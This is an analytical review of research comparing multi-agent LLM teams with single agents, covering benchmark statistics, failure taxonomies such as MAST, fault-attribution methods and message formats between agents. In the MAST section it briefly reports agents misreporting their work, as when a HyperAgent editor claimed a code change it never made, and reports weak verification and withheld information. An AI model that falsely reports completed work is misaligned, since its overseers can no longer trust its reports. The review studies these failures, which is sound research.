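SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are the most relevant benchmarks here because they require agents to write and run code. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a bug report and must produce a patch that passes the project's tests. The single agent fixed 52.2% of the bugs, the hybrid team 51.1%, the centralised team 50.6%, the decentralised team 49.4% and the independent team 44.4%. On Terminal-Bench, where the tasks include configuring networks and training models, the independent team completed 35.0%, the single agent 34.4% and the centralised team 27.8%.

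Each model attempted 20 tasks per arrangement on these two benchmarks, so one task changes a score by five percentage points, and the margin of error for a single score is about plus or minus 20 points. The averages are more stable, but differences of one or two points between them mean little. (They cover nine models, although the paper's description of the experiment mentions eight.) A bug report also usually needs one consistent patch, so these results are better evidence about sharing a small repair than about building a large program from separate modules.

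### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to predict each configuration's score from measurements such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the single agent's success rate P. With each measurement in standard deviations from its average, the equation makes the effect of adding agents proportional to

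0.040 − 0.236 × P

This is zero at P ≈ 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the equation predicts that more agents lower the score.

The results on the two programming benchmarks fit this pattern well. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 25% to 35% in teams. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and 30% to 55% in teams. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 cases, where a case is one model on one benchmark. Their table of scores has 18 such cases, and the threshold is correct for 17 of them if teams count as helping whenever the best of the four teams beats the single agent.

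That test favors the teams, because the best of four noisy scores will often beat a low single-agent score by luck. The four teams' average score was lower than the single agent's in all nine cases where the single agent scored at least 45%, and higher in six of the nine where it scored less. Chance may explain part of this pattern too, since luck on the 20 tasks can lower the single agent's score, making it easier for the teams to beat, or raise it, making it harder.

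The regression gives the threshold weaker support than its precise value suggests. The estimate of 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.487, where p is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero). The estimate of −0.236 has p = 0.004 in the basic analysis, but p = 0.105 once the researchers allow for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The single agent's own success rate remains significant after this correction, but its coefficient is positive. This means teams do well on the same tasks as single agents, which does not show that teams lose their advantage on those tasks. In the abstract of the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which fits the evidence better.

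The equation also explains only about 37% of the variation in scores that it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

Predicting which arrangement will do best is easier than predicting an exact score, and the full equation picks the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back from fitting. However, those configurations come from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried the equation on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, it predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, but a centralised or decentralised team always did better.

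### What "17.2 times" measures

The study measured error amplification, relative to a single agent, of 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. In centralised teams, an orchestrator checks the workers' answers before combining them.

Kim and colleagues estimate amplification from the tokens in the traces, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The factor of 17 for independent teams therefore does not mean that they fail 17 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

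In the regression, error amplification has no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658), but its product with the single agent's success rate does (p = 0.022, or 0.030 after allowing for similarity within benchmarks). This suggests that amplification does more damage on tasks that one agent handles well. However, the result is no longer significant after a separate correction for testing 19 effects at once. The researchers also assigned each arrangement a single amplification value and used it on every benchmark. With only five values, the regression can hardly separate amplification from other differences between the five arrangements. The figures support the idea that checking before combining helps, but they do not show how much of the difference in success is due to checking.

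The breakdown of errors is more direct evidence of whether splitting a task removes difficulty or moves it. Centralised teams left out established facts in 8.3% of cases, against 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. They introduced a new kind of error, in which agents misread messages or disagreed about the state of the task, but it occurred in only 1.8% of cases, compared with 12.4% in hybrid teams. The baseline rate of numerical errors, which include unit-conversion mistakes like the one in the shop, was 20.9% to 24.1%. It fell to 18.3% with an orchestrator or a debate and rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams.

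### How the budget shapes the result

According to Kim and colleagues, every arrangement had the same reasoning budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Dividing 4,800 tokens among those turns gives about 670 per turn for the single agent, 170 for the centralised team and 110 for the hybrid team, which is enough for a short paragraph. Under this limit, every message between agents uses tokens that could have gone into solving the task.

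The paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with an equal budget. Single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, at nearly the same success rate, which implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. The limits on turns also differed, with 10 for a single agent and up to 45 for the three workers in a centralised team. If the budgets were equal, some of the teams' losses reflect agents that had too few tokens for reasoning. If the teams used more, the losses count more heavily against them, but the extra computation may explain some of their gain on Finance Agent.

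In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested one agent and five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, most of the teams did better than the single agent. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team, a debate, 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent reached 42.6%, and the three kinds of team in which several agents considered the whole question came within a percentage point of it. Teams that split the question into parts remained further behind, at 39.9% when the parts ran in parallel and 38.7% when they ran in sequence. A larger budget thus made up for the disadvantage of having several agents, but not for that of dividing the question. The agents had no tools and ran no code, so the experiment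 tests only reasoning and communication.

A defender of agent teams can fairly reply that few users care about tokens for their own sake. Someone who needs an answer quickly may gladly pay for several agents to work at once, and a comparison at equal cost ignores the time saved. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that a team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal research benchmark. It also reported that teams typically use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about 4 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. A company with a valuable question might accept that trade. The benchmark result shows how well the team performed, but not how much of its advantage a single agent with the same token budget would have matched.

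The other part of the defence concerns limited context. A budget of 4,800 tokens fits easily into one agent's history, so Kim and colleagues' experiment hardly tests long jobs, where an agent starts to lose track of what it has read. Tran and Kiela tested a version of this problem by damaging the text that the agents received. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but a team working in sequence was clearly better when they replaced 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead at every level they tried.

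Comparisons in programming show similar results. In *CodeTeam*, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write entire repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. With matched computing time, the team's code passed 48.25% of the tests and a single agent's passed 45.80%. No system, whether a team or a single agent, fully completed any of the 520 attempts. In CooperBench, where two agents share a piece of coding work, a single agent did better than the pair, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

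### One task cut in four ways

A team and a single agent usually differ in several ways at once, including their prompts and how they repair errors. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, isolated the effect of dividing the work. The task was to work out value-added tax on sales, most of them between countries. It required five decisions: the type of goods or service, the country whose tax applies, the rate, any exemption, and whether a "reverse charge" makes the customer account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos assigned these decisions to one, two, three or five workers, keeping the model, tools and orchestrator the same. A separate single agent worked without an orchestrator. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times, and a program containing the tax rules supplied the correct answer to every decision.

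This made it possible to find the first wrong decision in each of the 200 runs per arrangement:

| Arrangement | Correct | First error in country | First error in rate | First error in reverse charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 30 | 0 | 19 |
| One worker | 72.0% | 23 | 0 | 33 |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 0 | 15 | 19 |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 6 | 1 | 39 |

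Splitting the work among several workers removed some errors and moved others to different decisions. With one worker, 23 runs first went wrong on the country. With two workers, none did, and the total number of runs that went wrong fell from 56 to 34, although 15 now first went wrong on the rate. With five workers, the total rose to 46. Most of those errors came at the last decision, where one worker had to reconcile records produced by the other four.

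With only 40 cases, the differences are uncertain. The 11-point gain from one worker to two is not statistically significant after correction for the four comparisons Santos planned in advance. Santos also gave the single agent a longer prompt, which brought its token use close to that of the two-worker team. It then scored 76.5%, 6.5 points below the team, with a plausible range from 16.5 points below to 2.5 above. The team's larger token budget could therefore still explain its higher score, although a similar budget raised the single agent's score by only one point.

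Santos then replaced one decision in each case with a wrong record in the correct format. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with two or more, because later workers treated the record as settled once it had passed the format checks. Lost messages did much less harm. When Santos made a worker's first attempt time out, most arrangements recovered to about their usual accuracy, and the single worker under the orchestrator rose to 88.0%, the highest score in the study. It ran the whole task again and the checks filtered the attempts, which took nearly three times its normal number of tokens. As in MAKER, repetition made the results much more reliable, but here the work was not split among workers.

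The experiment at first contained a faulty handoff. The specification for the reverse-charge worker omitted the invoice lines it needed to calculate the tax, so the worker received them only if an earlier worker happened to repeat them. Two-worker teams consistently failed the cases that required an amount until Santos corrected the specification and reran the main experiment. This was the same kind of fault as the missing unit in the shop, but a person designing the team carefully had introduced it.

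### How many agents to use

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book on software projects, which observed that adding people can slow a project down. The agents filled fixed roles, including product manager, architect and engineer, and all used the same model from the company Moonshot. The best team size was about eight agents for seven of the applications and six for the other.

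"Best" here means the fewest tokens per agent, T(n)/n, where T(n) is the total used by n agents. This measure can favour a larger team even if the extra agents accomplish nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project has a fixed cost of 64,000 tokens, that each agent adds b tokens, and that communication adds 1,000 × n². The cost per agent is then

64,000/n + b + 1,000n

which is lowest at n = 8. The total cost, though, is lowest with one agent and rises with every agent added. The totals that Wu, Liang and Hu measured also kept rising. Since they did not compare the quality of the applications across team sizes, their result does not show that eight agents build better software than one.

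A second experiment did measure quality, on five web applications. A team with a coordinator and specialists completed 85.7% of the required functions on average, and Claude Code completed 82.0% with about the same number of tokens. Nearly all of the gain came from two applications. The team took longer, 215 seconds against 160, mostly because it needed more than twice as long on one application. In the tax study, too, the typical time per case rose with the number of workers, from 12 seconds with one to 18 with five, because most decisions had to wait for earlier ones. The parallel speed that defenders of teams cite requires subtasks that can run at the same time.

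### Which tasks gain from splitting

The best-supported predictor of whether a team will outperform a single agent is whether its members can finish their parts without one another's results. Task difficulty is a poor predictor by comparison. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance Agent scored 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42, yet teams did far better than single agents on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft. But the evidence that independent parts favor teams is narrow, because the only large average gain among the six benchmarks comes from 50 financial questions.

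A low single-agent score also makes a gain from using a team more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Single agents completed only 34.4% of Terminal-Bench, yet most teams did worse. In *DrugCoding* (2026), a test of programming for drug research, one OpenAI model scored 92.2% alone, well above any 45% threshold, and 98.4% in a team. Three of the other six models did worse in teams. The choice of model also mattered in *WybeCoder* (2026), where agents write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. Dividing a proof into smaller goals helped Gemini 3 but hurt GPT-5 and two Claude models.

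Kim and colleagues also list a large number of tools as a warning sign, arguing that coordination overhead grows with the number of tools. Their data give this little support. The effect is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarity within benchmarks (p = 0.205), and teams fared better on Workbench, with 16 tools, than on Terminal-Bench, with two.

Where a task is divided may matter more than how many parts it is divided into. In the tax task, the two- and three-worker teams did equally well, and in both, one worker decided the rate, the exemption and the reverse charge. Accuracy dropped when Santos split those decisions between workers, because the last one depended on all the others. For a program, this suggests keeping code that relies on the same facts with one agent and dividing the work where the parts need to exchange little information.

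## Studies of failures in recorded runs

A score shows that a team failed, but not how. Santos's tax experiment had a program that supplied the correct answer to every decision, but few tasks do, so researchers usually read the traces and label what went wrong.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

The best-known set of labels is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues drew up from 150 traces of five systems working on programming and mathematics. Six experts read the traces without a prior list of failures, grouped the faults they found, and stopped when further traces produced no new kinds. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Even if only one expert read each trace, 20 hours per expert would allow 48 minutes per trace, or about 300 lines a minute, so the experts must have skimmed much of the text.

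Three annotators then tried out the labels on 15 traces, in three rounds of five. In each round they labelled the traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds their agreement averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The allowance for chance agreement matters because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces. Two readers who each gave a label to 15% of traces at random would still agree on about 75% of them.

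Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some worked examples to o1, an OpenAI model, so that it could label more traces than people could read. It agreed with the human labels on 94% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were ones that people had not marked. It then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems.

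The published percentages are shares of all labels, not of runs, and add up to 100. For example, repeated steps make up 15.7% of labels, but they occurred in 327 of the 400 runs that used open models, and therefore in at least 19.9% of all 1,642 runs. The last column of the table shows roughly where each kind of failure falls among the seven stages.

| Failure | Category | Share of labels | Stage where it usually shows |
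|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a finished step | System design | 15.7% | Writing, checking |
| Acts against its own reasoning | Inter-agent misalignment | 13.2% | Writing, exchanging |
| Does not recognise when to stop | System design | 12.4% | Checking |
| Ignores a task requirement | System design | 11.8% | Writing |
| Verifies wrongly | Task verification | 9.1% | Checking |
| Verifies partly or not at all | Task verification | 8.2% | Checking |
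| Drifts away from the task | Inter-agent misalignment | 7.4% | Writing |
| Does not ask for clarification | Inter-agent misalignment | 6.8% | Reading |
| Stops too early | Task verification | 6.2% | Checking |
| Loses earlier conversation | System design | 2.8% | Any |
| Restarts the conversation | Inter-agent misalignment | 2.2% | Exchanging |
| Ignores another agent's input | Inter-agent misalignment | 1.9% | Reading |
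| Departs from its role | System design | 1.5% | Any |
| Withholds information | Inter-agent misalignment | 0.85% | Exchanging |

More than a third of the labels concern checking a result or deciding when to stop. In one run of AG2 (formerly AutoGen), an assistant correctly pointed out that a problem about ribbon lacked the data needed to solve it, but the other agent kept telling it to continue. In a run of HyperAgent, where a planner directs other agents that search, edit and run code, the editor reported a change to the web library Flask that it had not made. The next test failed because the old code was still there.

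No row in the table belongs mainly to splitting, combining or running. The choice of systems partly explains this. Nearly half the traces come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which assign the coding to a programmer or engineer role, and more than a third come from AG2 answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Few of these runs involved joining programs that different agents had written separately, so the collection provides little evidence of how often such joins fail. The hand-labelled failures in CooperBench and ParallACT, where agents edit the same code at once, are more direct evidence. In the shop example, a reader using MAST would probably mark agent B's failure to ask about the unit and the missing test of the joined program. None of the 14 labels covers the orchestrator's incomplete specification, which is the reason both failures mattered.

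### What the percentages support

In the third version of the paper, system design accounts for about 44% of labels, inter-agent misalignment for 32% and task verification for 24%. The first two together make up about 77%. A widely repeated claim that specification and coordination problems cause 79% of failures in agent teams is based on the shares in an earlier version. A larger problem is that the claim treats labels as causes. The "system design" labels describe things that agents did, such as repeating a step or ignoring a requirement, and someone must still judge whether the design or the language model was responsible. Cemri and colleagues list the limits of the model among the possible reasons for an ignored requirement.

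"Inter-agent misalignment" is also broader than its name suggests. Almost two-thirds of its labels are for acting against one's own reasoning or drifting from the task, and an agent working alone can do both. The two failures that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3% of all labels. However, withheld information is much harder to spot than repeated steps, because a reader has to compare what one agent knew with what it told another.

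The figures also depend on the boundaries between labels. In two of the published HyperAgent examples, the agent that searches the code worked out a possible fix but sent the planner only the relevant pieces of code. Cemri and colleagues label one case as withheld information, which has a share of 0.85%, and the other as a mismatch between reasoning and action, which has a share of 13.2%. A slightly different labelling rule could therefore greatly change how important poor communication appears.

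No label is specifically for misreading. In one of those two runs, the agent that executes code sent the planner some output and noted that it was "just an example". The planner thanked the agent for running the test and assumed that the test had passed. This run is labelled as withheld information and departing from a role, neither of which describes the planner's mistake.

These rates are also dated. Nearly two-thirds of the traces came from runs with GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Another 200 traces came from runs with CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023. These runs received an average of 6.9 different labels each, compared with 2.5 for runs with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so this obsolete model disproportionately affects the overall shares.

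### The chess program and two repairs

ChatDev once produced a chess program that compiled and passed its review phases but was unusable. It had errors that appeared only when someone ran it, and no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. MetaGPT's attempt at the same task had a similar problem. Its first draft had rules for moving pawns and a comment to add the other pieces later. The tests for those pieces checked that the program allowed a legal move, such as a knight going from b1 to c3, but not that it refused illegal ones, so a program that allowed every move could have passed. Cemri and colleagues found many similar checks that covered only whether the code compiled or still contained comments marking unfinished work, even when the prompt asked for thorough verification.

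They then tried two repairs to ChatDev, keeping GPT-4o as the model. ChatDev's agents have the job titles of a software company, and in some traces the chief product officer had ended a discussion before the chief executive agreed. The first repair rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. Success on 32 small programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. The second repair replaced the one-way sequence of phases with a loop, which ended when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a set number of repetitions. This raised success from the original 25.0% to 40.6%.

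ChatDev solved 8 of the 32 tasks without repairs, 11 with the first repair and 13 with the second. If the second repair had no real effect and five tasks changed result by luck, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. The loop also gave the agents more attempts, and the paper does not separate the effect of those attempts from that of better checking. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, ChatDev already scored 89.6% without repairs, and the repairs raised this only to 90.3% and 91.5%.

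A second pair of repairs, to AG2, was tested on 200 mathematics problems with six repetitions, which makes the results statistically more reliable than those for the first pair. A clearer prompt with a verification section raised accuracy by about five percentage points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised accuracy by 4.6 points with GPT-4o. With GPT-4 the gain was less than one point, which could easily be due to chance.

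Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from a team's design, and that better language models alone will not remove them. The repairs improved results without a change of model, which supports the first claim, but they do not test whether better models alone would remove the failures.

The effects of design and model are easier to separate in the label counts for the open models, where both systems attempted the same 100 programming tasks. Design had a large effect on how the teams ended their work. With Qwen, ChatDev did not recognise when to stop in 94 runs, compared with 3 for MetaGPT, while MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev. The choice of model mattered more for meeting requirements. MetaGPT ignored a requirement in 94 runs with CodeLlama but in only 12 with Qwen. Changing the design also moved failures from one category to another. With GPT-4o,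 MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures of design and misalignment than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many failures of verification.

### Errors in runs that succeed

A fault found in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues checked this for ChatDev and MetaGPT, with about 30 runs of each. Repeated steps occurred in 20% of both ChatDev's successes and its failures. MetaGPT ignored a requirement in 33.3% of its successes and only 16.7% of its failures. The researchers called not recognising when to stop a critical fault because it appeared only in failed runs, but its percentages correspond to just two runs of each system.

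*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, fact-finding and programming. Teams of three, five or seven agents mostly debated for up to five rounds, reading one another's answers and reasons after the first. The paper's taxonomy of failures is based on the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer, 934 of which were programming tasks. A language model summarised each failed debate, suggested labels with supporting evidence and sorted the labels into six categories. Before seeing the taxonomy, three people described the errors in 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of its detailed labels.

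The most common category was failure to recover, which appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. In this category, the group does not repair an error or loses a correction it already has. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before anyone has checked the answer, appeared in 83.4%. Coordination problems appeared in 53%, misuse of tools or evidence in 45%, faulty reasoning in 43%, and poor communication in the narrow sense, such as not passing on information, in 14%. One debate could have several labels.

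Pitre and colleagues labelled errors in 500 successful debates on the non-programming tasks to see which errors distinguish failure from success. The labelling prompt did not reveal the outcome. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of these debates.

| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
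| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 35% | 18% |

Mistakes in reasoning and in the use of evidence were equally common in failed and successful debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that a team's success depends on whether it recovers from its mistakes. This is plausible, but part of the result is almost true by definition, since a debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover. The researchers also wrote the prompt for failed debates on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful debates allowed an empty list of errors. They therefore interpret only the large differences between the groups.

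Looking only at failures also hides how often debate helps. Across all the non-programming debates, the initial majority answer was wrong and the final answer right in 20.7% of cases, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and a correct minority lost the argument more often in the larger teams. Giving the agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. The runs compared differed only in that access, so this result is better evidence of a cause than the labels are.

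Agents simply misread tool output in only 14 of the 3,211 failed debates. In 300, they ignored a relevant result or did not share it, and in 715 they failed to find the evidence they needed or connected it to the wrong part of the question. Misreadings of the question itself were also more common than misreadings of tool output. Agents misunderstood the question in 351 debates and interpreted it differently from one another in 98. It is often impossible to tell from a trace whether an agent misread a result or ignored it, since the answer conflicts with the evidence either way.

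The programming debates provide especially little evidence about misread output, because the agents never saw the hidden tests or the resulting errors. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, agents overlooked an unusual case in 27.9% of failed debates, compared with 3.0% elsewhere, and in 37.1% an attempted repair of the code or calculation was still wrong. Teams solved only 5% to 17% of these problems, so many of the failures were probably competence failures, which better communication would not have prevented. Pitre and colleagues caution that debates do not represent software teams whose agents work mainly through shared files.

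### Naming the agent and step at fault

A developer who wants to repair a team needs to know where a run went wrong, as well as what kind of failure it contained. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a test of whether language models can find this out automatically. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. People marked the "decisive error" in each, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If a run has steps 1 to n, the decisive step is

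t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success

The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Accuracy fell towards zero on the longest traces. The human annotators were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved the accuracy of finding the decisive error by having a language model trace how errors lead to one another. The model first lists every visible error. It then draws a graph that links an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. From this graph it picks a likely decisive error. A second model examines the neighbouring steps, predicts how the run would have ended if the agents had acted correctly up to each point, and chooses the step whose correction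 brings the predicted answer closest to the right one.

Averaged over six language models, DCFA found the decisive step in 44.8% of the 126 shorter runs in Who&When, which have about 9 steps each. The best earlier method found it in 32.3%. On the 58 longer runs, which average 52 steps, DCFA found it in 20.7% and the earlier method in 16.7%, a difference of about two runs. Guessing at random among 52 steps would be right about 2% of the time. DCFA needs the correct answer to the task, which a developer often does not have.

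In one of these runs, an early error led to a wrong answer several steps later. Three agents had to find the missing character in a short program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, one agent returned an incomplete list of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed the list on without checking it. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution from the list, and the team answered "k" instead of the correct character, a backtick. DCFA attributes the failure to step 12, because correcting step 8 or 9 would only have reduced the damage. Someone counting failures by stage could reasonably assign this one to exchanging, reading or writing.

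Failures in Who&When are hard to attribute partly because it records what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs, including 44 in which an agent tried to fix bugs in real software. With the full record, the best method that only read the traces named the right agent or component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The larger fall for steps makes sense, because judging whether an agent misread a message requires seeing the message.

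Chen and colleagues also define fault differently. If a verifier is supposed to catch an agent's mistake and doesn't, they blame the verifier, because the run could still have succeeded until that point. For the shop, Zhang and colleagues' rule makes the orchestrator's specification the decisive error, since naming the unit there would have fixed everything that followed. If the verifier had been responsible for testing the joined program, Chen and colleagues' rule would put the failure at the checking stage. Using their rule will therefore give a higher count of checking failures for the same runs.

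People disagree even more when they receive no rule for choosing between explanations. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one case, an analyst faulted a step because they expected the agents to search the web first, while another considered the step a sensible attempt to write code. This disagreement is compatible with the high agreement on MAST, whose annotators had settled the definitions together and had to decide only whether a failure occurred somewhere in a run.

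The researchers argue that scores on Who&When are low because the benchmark accepts only one correct answer. When they instead ranked steps by how many experts had marked them, language models did much better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random guessing scores 0.13. Because this measure gives credit for a partly correct ranking, the scores do not show how often a model would send a developer straight to the right step.

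A more direct test is to correct the suspected step and run the team again from there. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the share of correctly identified steps rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain may be small partly because agents can behave differently each time, so one successful rerun does not prove that the corrected step was at fault. A developer would have to run the team several times both with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

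## Experiments on reading another agent's messages and programs

Experiments can show whether an agent misread a message or ignored it, which traces often cannot. The researcher knows what the message meant and can compare that with what the receiving agent did. In the clearest experiments, the agents share no codebase, so everything an agent knows about another's work comes from the messages and programs it receives.

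### Prose, data and code

Prose can express almost any request, but often has more than one meaning. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant the one in Illinois or Massachusetts. The paper reviews 18 protocols, or sets of rules, for communication between agents. Most handle the delivery and format of messages well, but have few mechanisms for clarifying or verifying what a message means.

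In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that prose always loses information. A language model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, and many different internal states can lead it to write the same sentence. The receiver therefore cannot recover the sender's exact state, and the errors build up from message to message. This argument shows that information is lost, but not that the receiver needed it. It also applies to data and code, since models write those as text too.

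Code specifies exactly what the computer will do. *From Everything-is-a-File to Files-Are-All-You-Need* (2026) contrasts a database query, which has one meaning, with a request to "find the relevant customer records". But the query does not show what the sender meant by "relevant". If it selects everyone who bought something in the past year, the receiver cannot tell whether the user asked for that period or the sender guessed it.

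The receiver also has to infer units, assumptions and side effects (changes a program makes besides producing its result). Suppose the shop's export program marks each sale as exported, to avoid exporting it twice. If agent B runs the program once to see the output, the next run produces an empty file, and the shop's report shows zero revenue.

In the original example, agent B could have worked out the unit from the line of agent A's program that converted prices to whole cents. But B opened only the sample file, so the program could not prevent the misreading.

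### Passing the same facts through six agents

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested whether the format of a message affects how well its contents survive repeated rewriting. Each message was a work briefing with twelve invented facts, such as a deadline, the owner of a task or something the team must not do. Six agents in turn rewrote the briefing, each seeing only the previous version. Zeng compared five formats: ordinary prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON (a common data format with labelled fields), and two kinds of plain list. A strong model then answered twelve questions using only the final message.

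When DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the rewriting, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format. Careful prose kept all of them and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON, which kept 99.8%. Format mattered much more with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, which preserved between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. With JSON, only 80% survived the first rewriting, when the model had to sort prose into fields, but only another 5 percentage points were lost over the next five rewritings. With careful prose, 96% survived the first rewriting and 14.5 points were lost over the next five. Careful prose still finished slightly ahead of JSON, but the difference could be due to chance.

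Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one partway through the small model's chains. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The agents could not correct this error because nothing else in the briefing identified the right person. They might have noticed an error that contradicted another fact. Still, JSON preserved the wrong name about as well as the right one.

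These results count against the claim that errors always build up when agents communicate in prose. However, Zeng told the agents to pass on everything, whereas agents in a working team usually select and summarise. The experiment also did not test programs as a format.

Fixed fields do not always help agents deliver messages either. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) gave each of 25 agents an encrypted message and the key to another agent's message. Agents could contact only their neighbours in a network, so each one needed others to forward its message to the agent with the right key and return the decoded text. The agents communicated either by filling in fixed fields or by writing prose. On a chain network, Qwen3.8-27B agents recovered 55% of their messages with fixed fields and 96% with prose. On a ring, Gemma4-31B agents did better with fixed fields, at 89% against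 77%. Each figure averages only three runs. The agents did not have to interpret the encrypted text, so the experiment tests forwarding more than reading.

### Agora: a protocol that agents write themselves

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) introduces Agora, a system designed to combine the flexibility of prose with the low cost of ordinary programs. In the paper's main example, an agent called Alice manages bookings for guided tours in London and gets weather forecasts from an agent called Bob.

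1. Alice asks for a forecast in prose. Bob's language model looks it up and replies in prose.
2. After several such exchanges, Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol, and finds none.
3. The two agents negotiate in prose and agree on a protocol document. Alice will send a date and a location. Bob will return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy.
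4. Each agent writes a program, called a routine, for its own side of the exchange.
5. Alice's routine now sends each request with the document's hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Bob's routine replies, and neither side needs a language model.
6. If a routine fails, the agents return to prose.

The hash confirms that both agents have the same document, but they may still interpret it differently. The document defines the temperature only as the one predicted "for that day", so Bob's routine could return the day's high while Alice's treats the number as an average. A location can be any text, so "Springfield" is still ambiguous.

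The document also does not specify what Bob should return when a figure is missing. If Bob's routine returned zero for missing precipitation, Alice's would treat the day as dry and not warn the customer about heavy rain. The agents would not go back to exchanging prose messages, because neither routine would have failed. During the negotiation, Alice had approved the design as "simple and unambiguous".

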